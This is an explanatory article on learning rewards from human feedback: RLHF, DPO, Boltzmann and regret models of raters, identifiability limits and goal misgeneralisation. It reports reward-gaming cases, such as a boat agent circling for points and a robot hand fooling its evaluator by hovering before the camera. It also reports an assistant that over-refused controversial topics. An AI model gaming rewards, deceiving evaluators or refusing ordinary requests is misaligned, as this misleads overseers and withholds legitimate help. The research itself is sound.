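# Modelling human preferences and interpreting policies learned by reinforcement learning

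## From human judgments to a trained policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns, by trial and error, which behaviour earns a high numerical score. For many tasks nobody can specify that score in advance, so developers build it from human judgments. People compare examples of the program's behaviour, a model learns to predict their comparisons, and the model's predictions serve as the score. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. They developed it on simulated robots and video games, and it later became a standard part of training for chat assistants such as ChatGPT. Two lines of research bear on how much to trust the result. One studies how people judge and choose, because turning judgments into numbers requires assumptions about both. The other studies the trained program, usually a large neural network, to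 find out how it turns observations into actions.

### Agents, policies and rewards

The program that acts is the agent, and whatever it acts on is the environment. At each step, the agent receives a possibly partial observation of the environment's state, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. The policy is the rule that maps the agent's observations to actions, often by giving each available action a probability. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole run. Designers often count later rewards for less, multiplying by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay, so that the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the field's vocabulary, defines the reinforcement learning problem as the search for a policy with the highest expected return.

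In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert gives the example of a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is higher when the room is near the target. At first the policy switches the heater more or less at random, and the temperature swings widely. Training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely, and after many runs the policy learns to turn the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise.

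That rule fits on one line, and anyone can check it. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters. A language model has billions of them. The trained policy may work very well, but it contains no short rule that a person could read.

### Why hand-written rewards go wrong

The thermostat's reward is easy to write because a thermometer measures what the owner cares about. Most tasks have no such instrument. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) ask what the reward should be for a household robot or for a car in busy city traffic. Even when success is easy to define, a reward that arrives only at the end may give the agent too little to learn from. Designers therefore add smaller, earlier rewards for things that usually accompany success, but the agent may then collect those without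 succeeding.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a video game in which players race boats but earn points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would measure racing performance well enough. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track. Without finishing the race, the agent scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The learning algorithm had worked correctly, since circling earned more reward than racing.

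### Learning the reward from comparisons

Someone who could not write a reward function for a boat race can still tell which of two boats is racing. RLHF exploits this difference between specifying good behaviour and recognising it. The modern form of the method dates from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, who built on earlier research into learning from preferences. Their system ran a loop:

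1. The current policy acts in the environment, and the system cuts pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, from the recordings.
2. A person watches each pair and picks the better clip, or marks the two as equally good. Pairs that the person cannot compare drop out of the data.
3. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It gives a number to each moment of behaviour, and the further one clip's total exceeds the other's, the more confidently it predicts that people will prefer that clip (the formula for this is the Bradley–Terry model).
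4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more of the predicted reward. The changed policy then supplies new clips for comparison.

The reward model is used mainly to save human time. Deep reinforcement learning can require thousands of hours of experience, far too much for people to score by hand. In the 2017 experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions, and the average comparison took them three to five seconds. Kaufmann and colleagues add that keeping the reward model separate from the policy lets developers test the reward model on its own and continue training the policy on behaviour that nobody has labelled.

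Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons per task to train agents on eight simulated robotics tasks, and these agents nearly matched ones trained on the true rewards. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In Qbert the agent never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. But in the driving game Enduro, training on human feedback worked better than training on the game's score, because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking a car. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour for which nobody had a reward function, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

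After step 4, the process has to return to step 1. When the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, because it had not been trained on the behaviour that the policy later developed. In Pong this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score, so rallies went on without end. New comparisons can correct such a fault only if the person judging can tell what the agent is doing. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead hovered between the object and the camera, which the human evaluator mistook for a grasp.

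### From robots to language models

Lambert describes how the same scheme applies to a language model, with some changes. The prompt is the state, and the whole response is a single action that receives one reward. The next prompt usually does not depend on the response. Unlike the thermostat's policy, which started from nothing, this policy starts as a model that has already learned to continue text from the web.

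Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this scheme to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good responses. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate these, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings. Finally, they trained the policy on 31,000 further prompts, without human labels, to produce responses that the reward model scored highly. A penalty kept the policy close to the imitation-trained model, based on how much the two models' probabilities for the same text differed. Without such a constraint, a policy can start producing responses unlike any that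 people ranked, for which the reward model's scores are unreliable.

Contractors preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly the contractors and the researchers who instructed them. They did not claim to have captured human values more broadly.

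### How training has changed since

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, did away with the separate reward model. They kept the InstructGPT objective, which is high reward minus a penalty, of strength λ, for leaving a reference model. The policy that does best on this objective has a known form. It takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by exp(reward/λ), and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

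r(x, y) = λ log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + λ log Z(x)

where x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy, π_ref the reference model and Z(x) the rescaling factor. Z(x) is expensive to compute, but it is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. Human comparisons carry information only about such differences. Training can therefore work on the policy directly, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with most weight on the pairs that the policy currently gets most wrong. A reward function is still there, implicit in the policy, and it still rests on the Bradley–Terry assumption about how people choose. Developers do lose the chance to test a reward model before they train anything against it.

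Other changes concern where the judgments come from. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, kept human comparisons for helpfulness but gave the comparisons for harmlessness to a language model, which judged pairs of responses against about ten written principles. They had two complaints about human labels. Their earlier crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, and the resulting assistant often refused to discuss anything controversial. And nobody can look through tens of thousands of labels and see what objective they add up to, whereas a short list of principles is open to inspection. (How the judging model interprets the principles is less so.)

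A program can often check answers to mathematics and coding problems. *Tülu 3* (2024), an openly documented training recipe, gave training with such checks its name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A checking function replaces the reward model and gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. The Chinese company DeepSeek then used such rewards at large scale to train its reasoning model R1. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that developers must still choose what to reward besides correctness, such as style or length, and by how much.

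Developers increasingly use rubrics for the many tasks that have no checkable answer. A rubric is a list of explicit criteria that an AI judge scores one by one and combines into a reward. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubrics most compelling where partial credit, quality of explanation or safety matters. The CoastRunners problem can still occur with rubrics. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested models on prompts from HealthBench, a set of health conversations. After rubric training, the score for the appropriateness of answers fell from 54.1 to 26.0 for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 62.5 to 29.5 for a model twice the size. These scores also came from an AI judge rather than from people. But supervised fine-tuning raised both models' scores on the same measure, which suggests that the rubric reward caused the fall,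 rather than further training as such.

Developers now combine several of these methods in one model. According to Lambert, a common approach in 2026 is to train specialist models, each with its own reinforcement learning, and then train a single model to reproduce what the specialists do. Practice varies a good deal between laboratories. Kimi K3 drew on nine specialists and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra on more than ten. No single reward function describes what training pushed a model made this way towards.

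### An error in the reward, or in what the policy learned

In every case so far, the fault lay in the reward or in the people and judges behind it, but an agent can also go wrong when its reward is right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this with CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The agent receives 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else, as the designers intended. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced this failure.

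This is called goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but applies them to a different goal from the one its reward expressed. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a starker example, in which an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and trained alongside an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it and kept collecting negative rewards, even though it could observe its past rewards. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a less worrying failure of skill. Shah and colleagues use "goal" to describe behaviour only and do not require that the network represent a goal internally.

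For any agent trained from feedback, we need to ask both whether the reward captures what people want and what the policy has learned. Answering one question does not answer the other. Even a good reward function constrains the policy only in the situations that training covered. In the original CoinRun levels, "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward, so studying the reward could not have revealed which one the network had learned. Good behaviour does not prove that the reward is sound, because a weak training algorithm may miss a loophole that a stronger one would find, as Krakovna and colleagues observe. Nor does bad behaviour prove that the reward is flawed, as CoinRun shows. Fixing the problem in CoastRunners required a different reward, while fixing the one in CoinRun required different levels.

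With language models it can be hard to tell which kind of error has occurred. InstructGPT competently answered questions that its developers did not want answered, such as how to commit crimes. Shah and colleagues classify this as goal misgeneralisation because they think the model had learned to be informative even when the information was harmful. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) reports the same interpretation but calls it speculative. Caution is warranted because the reward itself may have favoured the harmful answers. For potentially harmful requests, Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness in the training data and asked contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. Settling the question would require seeing how the reward model scored the harmful answers.

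## Why reward design needs a model of human choice

A reward model outputs numbers, but the people who train it mostly supply choices. Suppose a rater prefers answer A to answer B. A may be much better or only slightly better, the rater may have misread B, or A may just be longer. The rewards that fit this choice depend on how the rater made it. Every method of learning a reward therefore contains a human model, which is an assumed relation between what people want and the choices or judgments they give.

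### From a percentage to a reward gap

The usual human model is Boltzmann rationality, under which people choose better options exponentially more often. If a person chooses from a set of options C, the probability of option c is

P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′))

where r is the reward, the sum runs over every option c′ in C, and β sets how consistently the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person almost always picks the best. With two options only the difference in reward matters, and the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model:

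P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

RLHF normally sets β to 1 and adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, training tries to reduce the loss

−log [1 / (1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))]

Suppose people prefer A to B 73 percent of the time. The average loss is smallest when the predicted share equals the observed one, which happens at a reward gap of ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1.0, if β is 1. If β is 2, the gap is about 0.5, because more consistent people need a smaller difference to produce the same split. The percentage alone can't determine which β is correct. A wrong β does limited harm, since halving every gap changes no ranking, but it matters in an objective like InstructGPT's, where halving the rewards has the same effect as doubling the penalty for diverging from the reference model.

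A bias, such as raters favouring longer answers, does more damage. Suppose A is longer than B, and a reward model trained on the raters' comparisons scores A one point higher. If the extra length is worth 0.4 points to the raters, A is better by only 0.6. If it is worth 1.0, the answers are equally good, and if it is worth 1.5, B is better even though the model scores it lower. Comparisons of many answers of different lengths would show how strongly length sways people, but not whether they want longer answers or mistake length for quality.

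Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive Boltzmann rationality for a person whose choices fall short of the best available reward by ε on average. Among all patterns of choice with that average shortfall, Boltzmann rationality is the most random, and a larger ε gives a smaller β. This justifies the formula if we know only the average size of a person's errors, but psychologists know much more than that. Kaufmann and colleagues note that the model is still widely used despite critics such as Lindner and El-Assady (2022), who call in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* for human models that vary with the person and the context and change over time.

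The assumption about errors also lets us infer how much better one option is than another. If raters never erred, A would win every comparison whether it was better by 0.1 or by 10, and the data would reveal only an order. An order is not enough when outcomes are uncertain. For example, knowing that someone prefers gold to silver and silver to nothing does not tell us whether they would take silver over a coin toss between gold and nothing. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that Boltzmann-rational comparisons are therefore more informative than error-free ones. The frequency of mistakes reveals how large each gap is, provided that people make mistakes as the formula assumes.

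### One scheme for many kinds of feedback

Besides comparing clips, people reveal what they want by demonstrating a task, pushing a robot's arm aside, or switching the robot off. Jeon and colleagues treat all of these as reward-rational choices. To interpret a new kind of feedback, a designer specifies the options the person had, whether explicit or implicit, and a grounding function that maps each option to robot behaviour that a reward function can score. The Boltzmann formula then gives the probability of the person's choice.

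| Feedback | Options the person had | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two clips on the screen | The clip itself |
| Demonstration | Every path the person could have taken | The path itself |
| Physical correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Off switch | Press it or leave it alone | Staying put from now on, or carrying on |
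| Praise or punishment | Praise, punish | What the robot did, or what the person had expected it to do |
| Hand-written reward | Every reward function the designer might have written | The behaviour that each one produces in the training environment |

The last row applies to the boat that circled a lagoon in CoastRunners. On this reading, the game's score was evidence of what the designers wanted rather than a full statement of it, and it was reliable only in situations they had in mind when they chose it.

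The learner then applies Bayes' rule. It starts with a probability for each candidate reward function, multiplies it by the probability that a person with that reward would have made the observed choice, and rescales the results to sum to one. If the choices are independent given the reward, the learner can combine different kinds of evidence by multiplying the probabilities of the choices under each reward function. In their small test environments, Jeon and colleagues found demonstrations most informative when the learner knew little, and comparisons more informative later.

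As the table shows, an advantage of comparisons is that the designer knows which options the person chose between, because the system presented both. For a demonstration or a correction, the designer has to guess what the alternatives were.

### What unlimited data leave open

Even with the right human model and unlimited data, several reward functions may fit equally well. Researchers call the reward identifiable if the data determine it up to differences that do not matter. The simplest ambiguity is a constant shift. Adding 5 to the reward at every time step raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so no comparison between them changes. The shift is harmless if every run has the same length, but if the agent can end a run early, the added reward gives it a reason to prolong the run.

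Potential shaping is a larger family of changes. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over a run, each state's potential enters once as a gain and once as an equal loss, and all that remains is a term fixed by the starting state. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so their ranking stays as it was.

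The equivalent reward functions can look strange. Suppose three rooms stand in a row, and an agent moves one room at a time. Entering the third room earns 10 points and ends the run, no other move earns anything, and γ is 0.9. Walking from the first room to the third is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the middle room is given a potential of 100 and the others zero, entering the middle room earns 90, going back loses 100, and going on to the third room loses a net 90. The direct walk is still worth 90 − 0.9 × 90 = 9, and a trip to the middle room and back is still worth 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0. A Boltzmann-rational person would behave identically under both reward functions, so no number of demonstrations could distinguish them.

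Skalse and colleagues prove that a Boltzmann-rational policy leaves two ambiguities in the reward function. One is potential shaping. The other is how reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes, because the person's behaviour depends only on the average. If an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, a reward of 10 in the first and 0 in the second produces the same behaviour as the reverse. Comparisons can reveal more about the reward than demonstrations. If people compare fragments of every length, down to single steps, their Boltzmann-rational choices determine the reward of every step that can occur.

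Skalse and colleagues find that most of the remaining ambiguity is harmless when the goal is the best policy for the environment that produced the data, but it becomes serious when the environment changes. In the chance example, the two reward functions are equivalent only while the odds are equal. In the worst case, a reward learned under one set of odds places no constraint on what is good under another. Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting data from several environments to narrow down the possible reward functions.

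### Goals and errors can trade places

All of this assumed that the learner knows the human model. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) asks what happens when the learner has to infer that model too. It describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The learner knows the person's policy π completely and looks for a pair (p, R) with p(R) = π.

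Any reward function at all will do. Whatever R is, there is a planner that ignores it and outputs π regardless. The obvious reply is to prefer the simplest pair, which Armstrong and Mindermann measure by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their main result is that this does not help. Every pair that fits contains enough information to reconstruct π, so it cannot be much simpler than π itself. Some absurd pairs add almost nothing to π:

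- a planner that always outputs π, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that grabs the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person in fact does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that seeks the lowest immediate reward, with that same reward function negated.

The first reading implies that the person wants nothing, and the second that the person never makes a mistake. A subtler problem arises if we reverse both parts of the pair that a sensible observer would endorse, so that the person wants the opposite of what we thought and acts against that goal. The reversed pair produces the same behaviour, and the reversal adds only a few characters of code.

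The argument needs a programming language in which such elementary operations are short, since a contrived language could make any favoured pair the simplest. The further claim that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support by pointing to how much detail a sensible planner must contain. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human error would have to include the sizes of such effects, and people from different cultures disagree about what counts as an error. The flipped pair is a problem even if the conjecture is false, because it is about as simple as the sensible one. Observing the person in more environments does not help here, although it does with potential shaping.

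In their example, a poker player, Alice, holds a full house and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and think, based on her cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confident manner, that he has the better hand. In this situation, opposite goals lead to the same action. An observer could tell the cases apart by checking whether the procedure in Alice's head weighs the cards or Bob's behaviour, but only if the observer already knows what the parts of that procedure refer to.

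Avoiding this result requires an assumption about people that does not come from watching them. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they specify which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Boltzmann rationality with a positive β is one. It rules out the perverse planner by assuming that people choose better options more often than worse ones, but it also makes a repeated mistake look like a preference. A designer can instead model particular biases, such as a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards, and estimate their strength along with the reward. The designer can also have the learner infer the planner from tasks where the reward is already known, and assume that people err in similar ways elsewhere. A third option is for the learner to start from noisy rationality and depart from it only as far as the data require. None of these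 approaches is safe by itself, but each assumes much less than that people are right.

Raters who favour long answers are a small example of the same problem. They may want longer answers and judge them well, or they may have no preference for length but be biased towards it when they judge. Developers who correct for length are assuming the second explanation, though the comparisons are consistent with both.

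### Wrong guesses about what people could do, or were trying to do

When people make systematic errors, a wrong model of their choices leads to wrong inferred rewards. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022), which proposes a human model that allows for such errors, argues that if Boltzmann rationality cannot explain what people do when their reward is known, it cannot recover the right reward from their behavior.

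A robot can infer the wrong preferences if it is mistaken about which options a person considered. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) imagine a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper, fuller packet beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

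Freedman and colleagues tested the effect in simulated grids where an agent had to reach a goal and avoid lava. The simulated person gave the best demonstration from one set of paths, while the robot assumed a different set. They sorted the mismatches by how the two sets overlapped and which contained the best path, then measured how much reward the robot lost compared with one that knew the right set. The median loss was zero in every class, but the averages differed widely. When the robot's assumed set included all of the person's paths, but only the assumed set contained the best path, the average loss was 0.23. When the person also had paths outside the assumed set, the average rose to 2.06, with a worst case of almost 25.

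In the worst cases, the robot mistakes the person's best option for their worst. Suppose the person has only two bad paths and takes the one with slightly less lava. If the robot overlooks the other bad path and assumes the alternatives were all shorter and had less lava, the person appears to have picked the worst option available. The robot then infers that people prefer lava and long paths. Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err on the side of assuming too many options, which makes this reversal less likely. Most of the option sets they tested were random samples rather than models of real human limitations, so their results are weak evidence of how often such errors occur in practice. But in a fifth grid they gave the simulated person a plausible habit of considering only paths that ended at the goal, and the robot again learned a badly wrong reward.

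Pairwise comparisons avoid the most obvious form of this error because both options are known, but they still have the peanut problem. If a rater overlooks a false statement in one answer, their choice doesn't account for it, but the reward model still receives the answer containing it.

A learner can also be wrong about a person's purpose. Someone who knows that a robot is watching may act to teach it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a person crossing a garden where walking on the grass is allowed. Someone who just wants to get across may take the pavement or the grass, but a teacher will take the grass to show that it is allowed. A robot that expects teaching will therefore treat a walk on the pavement as strong evidence that the grass is forbidden. That inference is far too strong if the person was only crossing the garden. If the robot instead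 assumes that a teacher is not teaching, its conclusions will be too weak.

Milli and Dragan prove that, when person and robot share a payoff, expecting no teaching from a person who teaches is never worse than expecting teaching from a person who doesn't. A robot that expects no teaching does at least as well with a teacher as with a non-teacher, and with a non-teacher it does at least as well as a robot that expects teaching. They then tested both robots on data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through grids with coloured tiles. Each of three colours was either safe or took away two points, so there were eight possible reward functions to infer. In one condition people were asked simply to earn points, and in the other they were told that a learner would watch. The robot that expected no teaching inferred the reward more accurately in both conditions, though the difference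 was not statistically significant in the teaching condition, where theory had predicted the opposite result. Part of the reason was that only 70 percent of the people asked to teach fitted the teaching model better than the model without teaching.

### How much error the standard models tolerate

Any real human model will contain several of these errors at once. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) frames the general question as how much of the mismatch someone must remove before the inferred reward is accurate. Nearly all the theory on this question concerns inferring a reward from demonstrations, which is called inverse reinforcement learning, rather than from comparisons.

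Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which deviations the three most common human models can tolerate. These models are perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy, in which a person seeks reward but also values keeping their actions random. Under the more lenient of their two standards, the learned reward must have the same best policies as the true one. The strict standard requires it to rank all policies in the same order, which matters because practical training often stops short of the best policy.

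| Assumed human model | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | None | None; the ranking is not guaranteed even without error |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, as long as the person takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes | A wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness only |

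Under the lenient standard, Boltzmann rationality still leads to the right conclusion about what is best even if people are more careful in some situations than in others and their errors follow no simple formula. It fails when people regularly choose the worse option, as with raters who give length too much weight. None of the three models tolerates an error in the discount factor, or in the person's beliefs about what actions lead to, under either standard.

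In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, for rewards that rank policies identically, to 1. They proved that any error about the discount factor or the environment, however small, can leave a distance of at least 0.5, which is roughly the distance between two unrelated rewards. They had previously presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would still give a nearly correct reward.

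The three rooms show how this can happen. Suppose the learner assumed a discount factor of 0.9 and chose the strange reward function, which fits the behaviour as well as the plain one. The designers then train an agent with a factor of 0.8. A trip to the middle room and back now earns 90 − 0.8 × 100 = 10 points, and repeating it forever is worth about 28. Walking to the third room is worth only 90 − 0.8 × 90 = 18, so the agent goes back and forth and never reaches the third room. With a large enough potential in the middle room, a discount factor of 0.89 would lead to the same behaviour.

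They proved something similar about behaviour. For any human model in which behaviour varies continuously with reward, including Boltzmann rationality, the assumed and actual behaviour can be as close as one likes while the inferred reward is almost entirely wrong. This can happen when a person chooses almost evenly between two options. A person who prefers A 50.5 percent of the time has a reward gap of 0.02 in favour of A, and one who prefers it 49.5 percent of the time has the same gap in favour of B. The distance measure ignores the overall size of rewards, so the tiny change from one to the other can count as a complete reversal. This mistake matters little if the person really is indifferent, but if they care a great deal and find the question hard, an almost even split may hide an important difference.

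The theorem about discounting does not apply to language models trained with single-turn RLHF, because the response does not affect the next prompt and the theorem excludes such environments. It does apply to agents that act over many steps. The result about small disturbances applies to both.

### Whether better human models give better rewards

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, though they too begin with a bad case. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they construct a person whose behaviour differs arbitrarily little from the assumed model but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The construction is contrived because it changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that appear in the data.

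Their main theorem excludes such cases and bounds the error:

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D

Here θ* stands for the parameters of the true reward, θ̃ for the inferred ones, and D for the average divergence between the person's behaviour and the model's predictions, over the situations the person visits. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as a reward parameter rises, an action that has become less attractive must not become more attractive again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because chocolate improves. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data determine a unique reward, and they give a simple navigation problem in which log-concavity fails.

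The experiments support the theorem. In three grids with an unknown reward at the goal, simulated people either underestimated how often their moves would go astray or gave too little weight to the future. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, the position of the landing pad was unknown, and the simulated players misjudged their thrusters or had not finished learning the game. In each case a small divergence in behaviour went with a small error in the reward. Hong and colleagues then collected games from 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. They trained a network to imitate these players and moved the assumed human model step by step from near-perfect play towards the imitation. The error in the inferred landing position fell as the model approached the human data.

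Hong and colleagues show that a small error in the discount factor causes a bounded divergence in behaviour, and hence a bounded error in the inferred reward, while Skalse and Abate show that it can make the inferred reward badly wrong. These results seem to conflict mostly because they allow different sets of reward functions. In the experiments, the learner had to find a single number. If the learner is told that the three rooms contain one prize and has to infer only its size, it cannot infer a reward of 90 points for entering the middle room. Skalse and Abate allow every reward function, including that one. They say a narrower set might avoid their negative results, as long as it still contains the true reward.

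The two also measure error differently. Skalse and Abate object that the distance between parameters can be tiny when two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders, and large when they rank them identically. This objection is sound in general but matters little when the parameter is the position of a landing pad. The bounds supporting the hopeful view can also be loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, the bound on the divergence in behaviour is 50, which is too large to be reassuring.

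So the theorems are compatible, but it remains unclear which of them best describes a given system. A reward model for text is a large neural network that can represent a vast range of reward functions, so it is closer to the assumptions of the pessimistic results. However, the functions found by training are not a random sample of those that fit, and strange ones may be rare among them. Skalse and Abate's theorems show which failures are possible, but not how often they occur. Hong and colleagues' experiments provide evidence of what happens in practice, but on problems much smaller than those developers now face. The test with human data was also favourable, because the sequence of improving models was constructed to lead to the right answer.

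Real improvements may not follow such a path. Even when an upper bound on the error falls at every step, the error itself may not, and Milli and Dragan give a case where a better predictor of behaviour is worse for inference. They compare two human models on nine observations of people who each have one of two goals. The first model gives the observed behaviour four times the probability that the second does. But when the models are used to infer the goals from the behaviour, the first gives the true goals a probability of 1/8 and the second gives them 4/27, which is slightly higher. The first model predicts well overall, but under it the one behaviour that both kinds of people share gives no information about the goal. In their experiment, a mixed model also predicted the would-be teachers much better but did not help the robot infer what they were teaching.

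Accuracy in predicting choices is therefore an incomplete test of a human model. A fuller test is whether the model recovers a reward that the experimenters already know, as they did in the grids and the landing game. For essays or medical advice, there is usually no known reward to check against.

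## Human models that fit real judgments better

The usual human model assumes that raters add up the reward in whatever they watch, see everything that matters, all want the same things, and make errors only at random. Researchers have tried replacing each of these assumptions. The new models generally describe people better, but most need information that comparisons alone do not contain.

### Judging decisions rather than totals

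Standard RLHF assumes that people comparing two short clips of an agent tend to prefer the one with the higher total reward, or partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people also care about where a clip starts and ends. Suppose a walker is 10 steps from a goal and loses one point per step. One clip shows three steps towards the goal, and another shows three steps away from it. Both total −3, so the partial-return model predicts an even split, although almost anyone would prefer the first.

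Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret, which measures how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best ones. Let V*(s) be the highest total that the agent can still earn from state s. If actions have predictable results, then

regret = V*(start) − [sum of rewards + V*(end)]

The walker starts at V* = −10. Three steps towards the goal bring V* to −7, so the regret is −10 − (−3 − 7) = 0. Three steps away bring it to −13, and the regret is −10 − (−3 − 13) = 6, because each wrong step loses one point and undoing it loses another. Regret replaces total reward in the Bradley–Terry formula, with lower regret treated as better. The model then predicts that people will prefer the first clip 99.8 percent of the time.

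When outcomes depend on chance, regret sums V*(s) − Q*(s, a) over the clip, where Q*(s, a) is the best expected total after taking action a in state s. Buying a lottery ticket that loses money on average therefore has positive regret even if the ticket wins. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and how the question is asked.

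Regret also makes the reward easier to identify. Only clips made up entirely of best actions have zero regret, so with unlimited comparisons these clips rank highest and show which actions are best in every state. Any reward function that reproduces the preferences must then have the same best policies. This works even if people never make mistakes, which is not true of the usual model. Consider a gamble with an even chance of losing 10 points or winning a prize, against a safe option worth nothing. Error-free raters who judge by total reward will rank a win above the safe option and the safe option above a loss, whether the prize is 9 points or 11. Their rankings therefore don't show that the gamble is worth taking only when the prize is 11. Raters who judge by regret would prefer both outcomes of the gamble to the safe option if the prize was 11, and would prefer the safe option to both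 outcomes if it was 9.

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught volunteers a game in which a van crosses a grid, earning 50 dollars at its destination and losing 50 if it hits a sheep. Fifty people then made 1,812 usable comparisons. On comparisons held back from fitting, the average loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the model based on totals and 0.69 for guessing, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 57, 54 and 50 percent for the choices people actually made. The regret model did better even though the researchers had selected some of the pairs specifically to help the totals model, but it still left much of what people chose unexplained. With about 90 comparisons or fewer, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often, while with about 180 or more, both models always did. The volunteers knew the rewards and had practised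 the game, so the study is weak evidence about raters who cannot tell good play from bad.

The main difficulty is computing V*. It depends on the reward function, which changes as the reward model is trained, so in principle the developers have to solve the whole task again after every update. Knox and colleagues instead approximate V*. They take a set of policies, calculate in advance how much of each reward-relevant feature each policy would collect, and estimate V* from the policy that scores highest under the current reward. Their main method works only if the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

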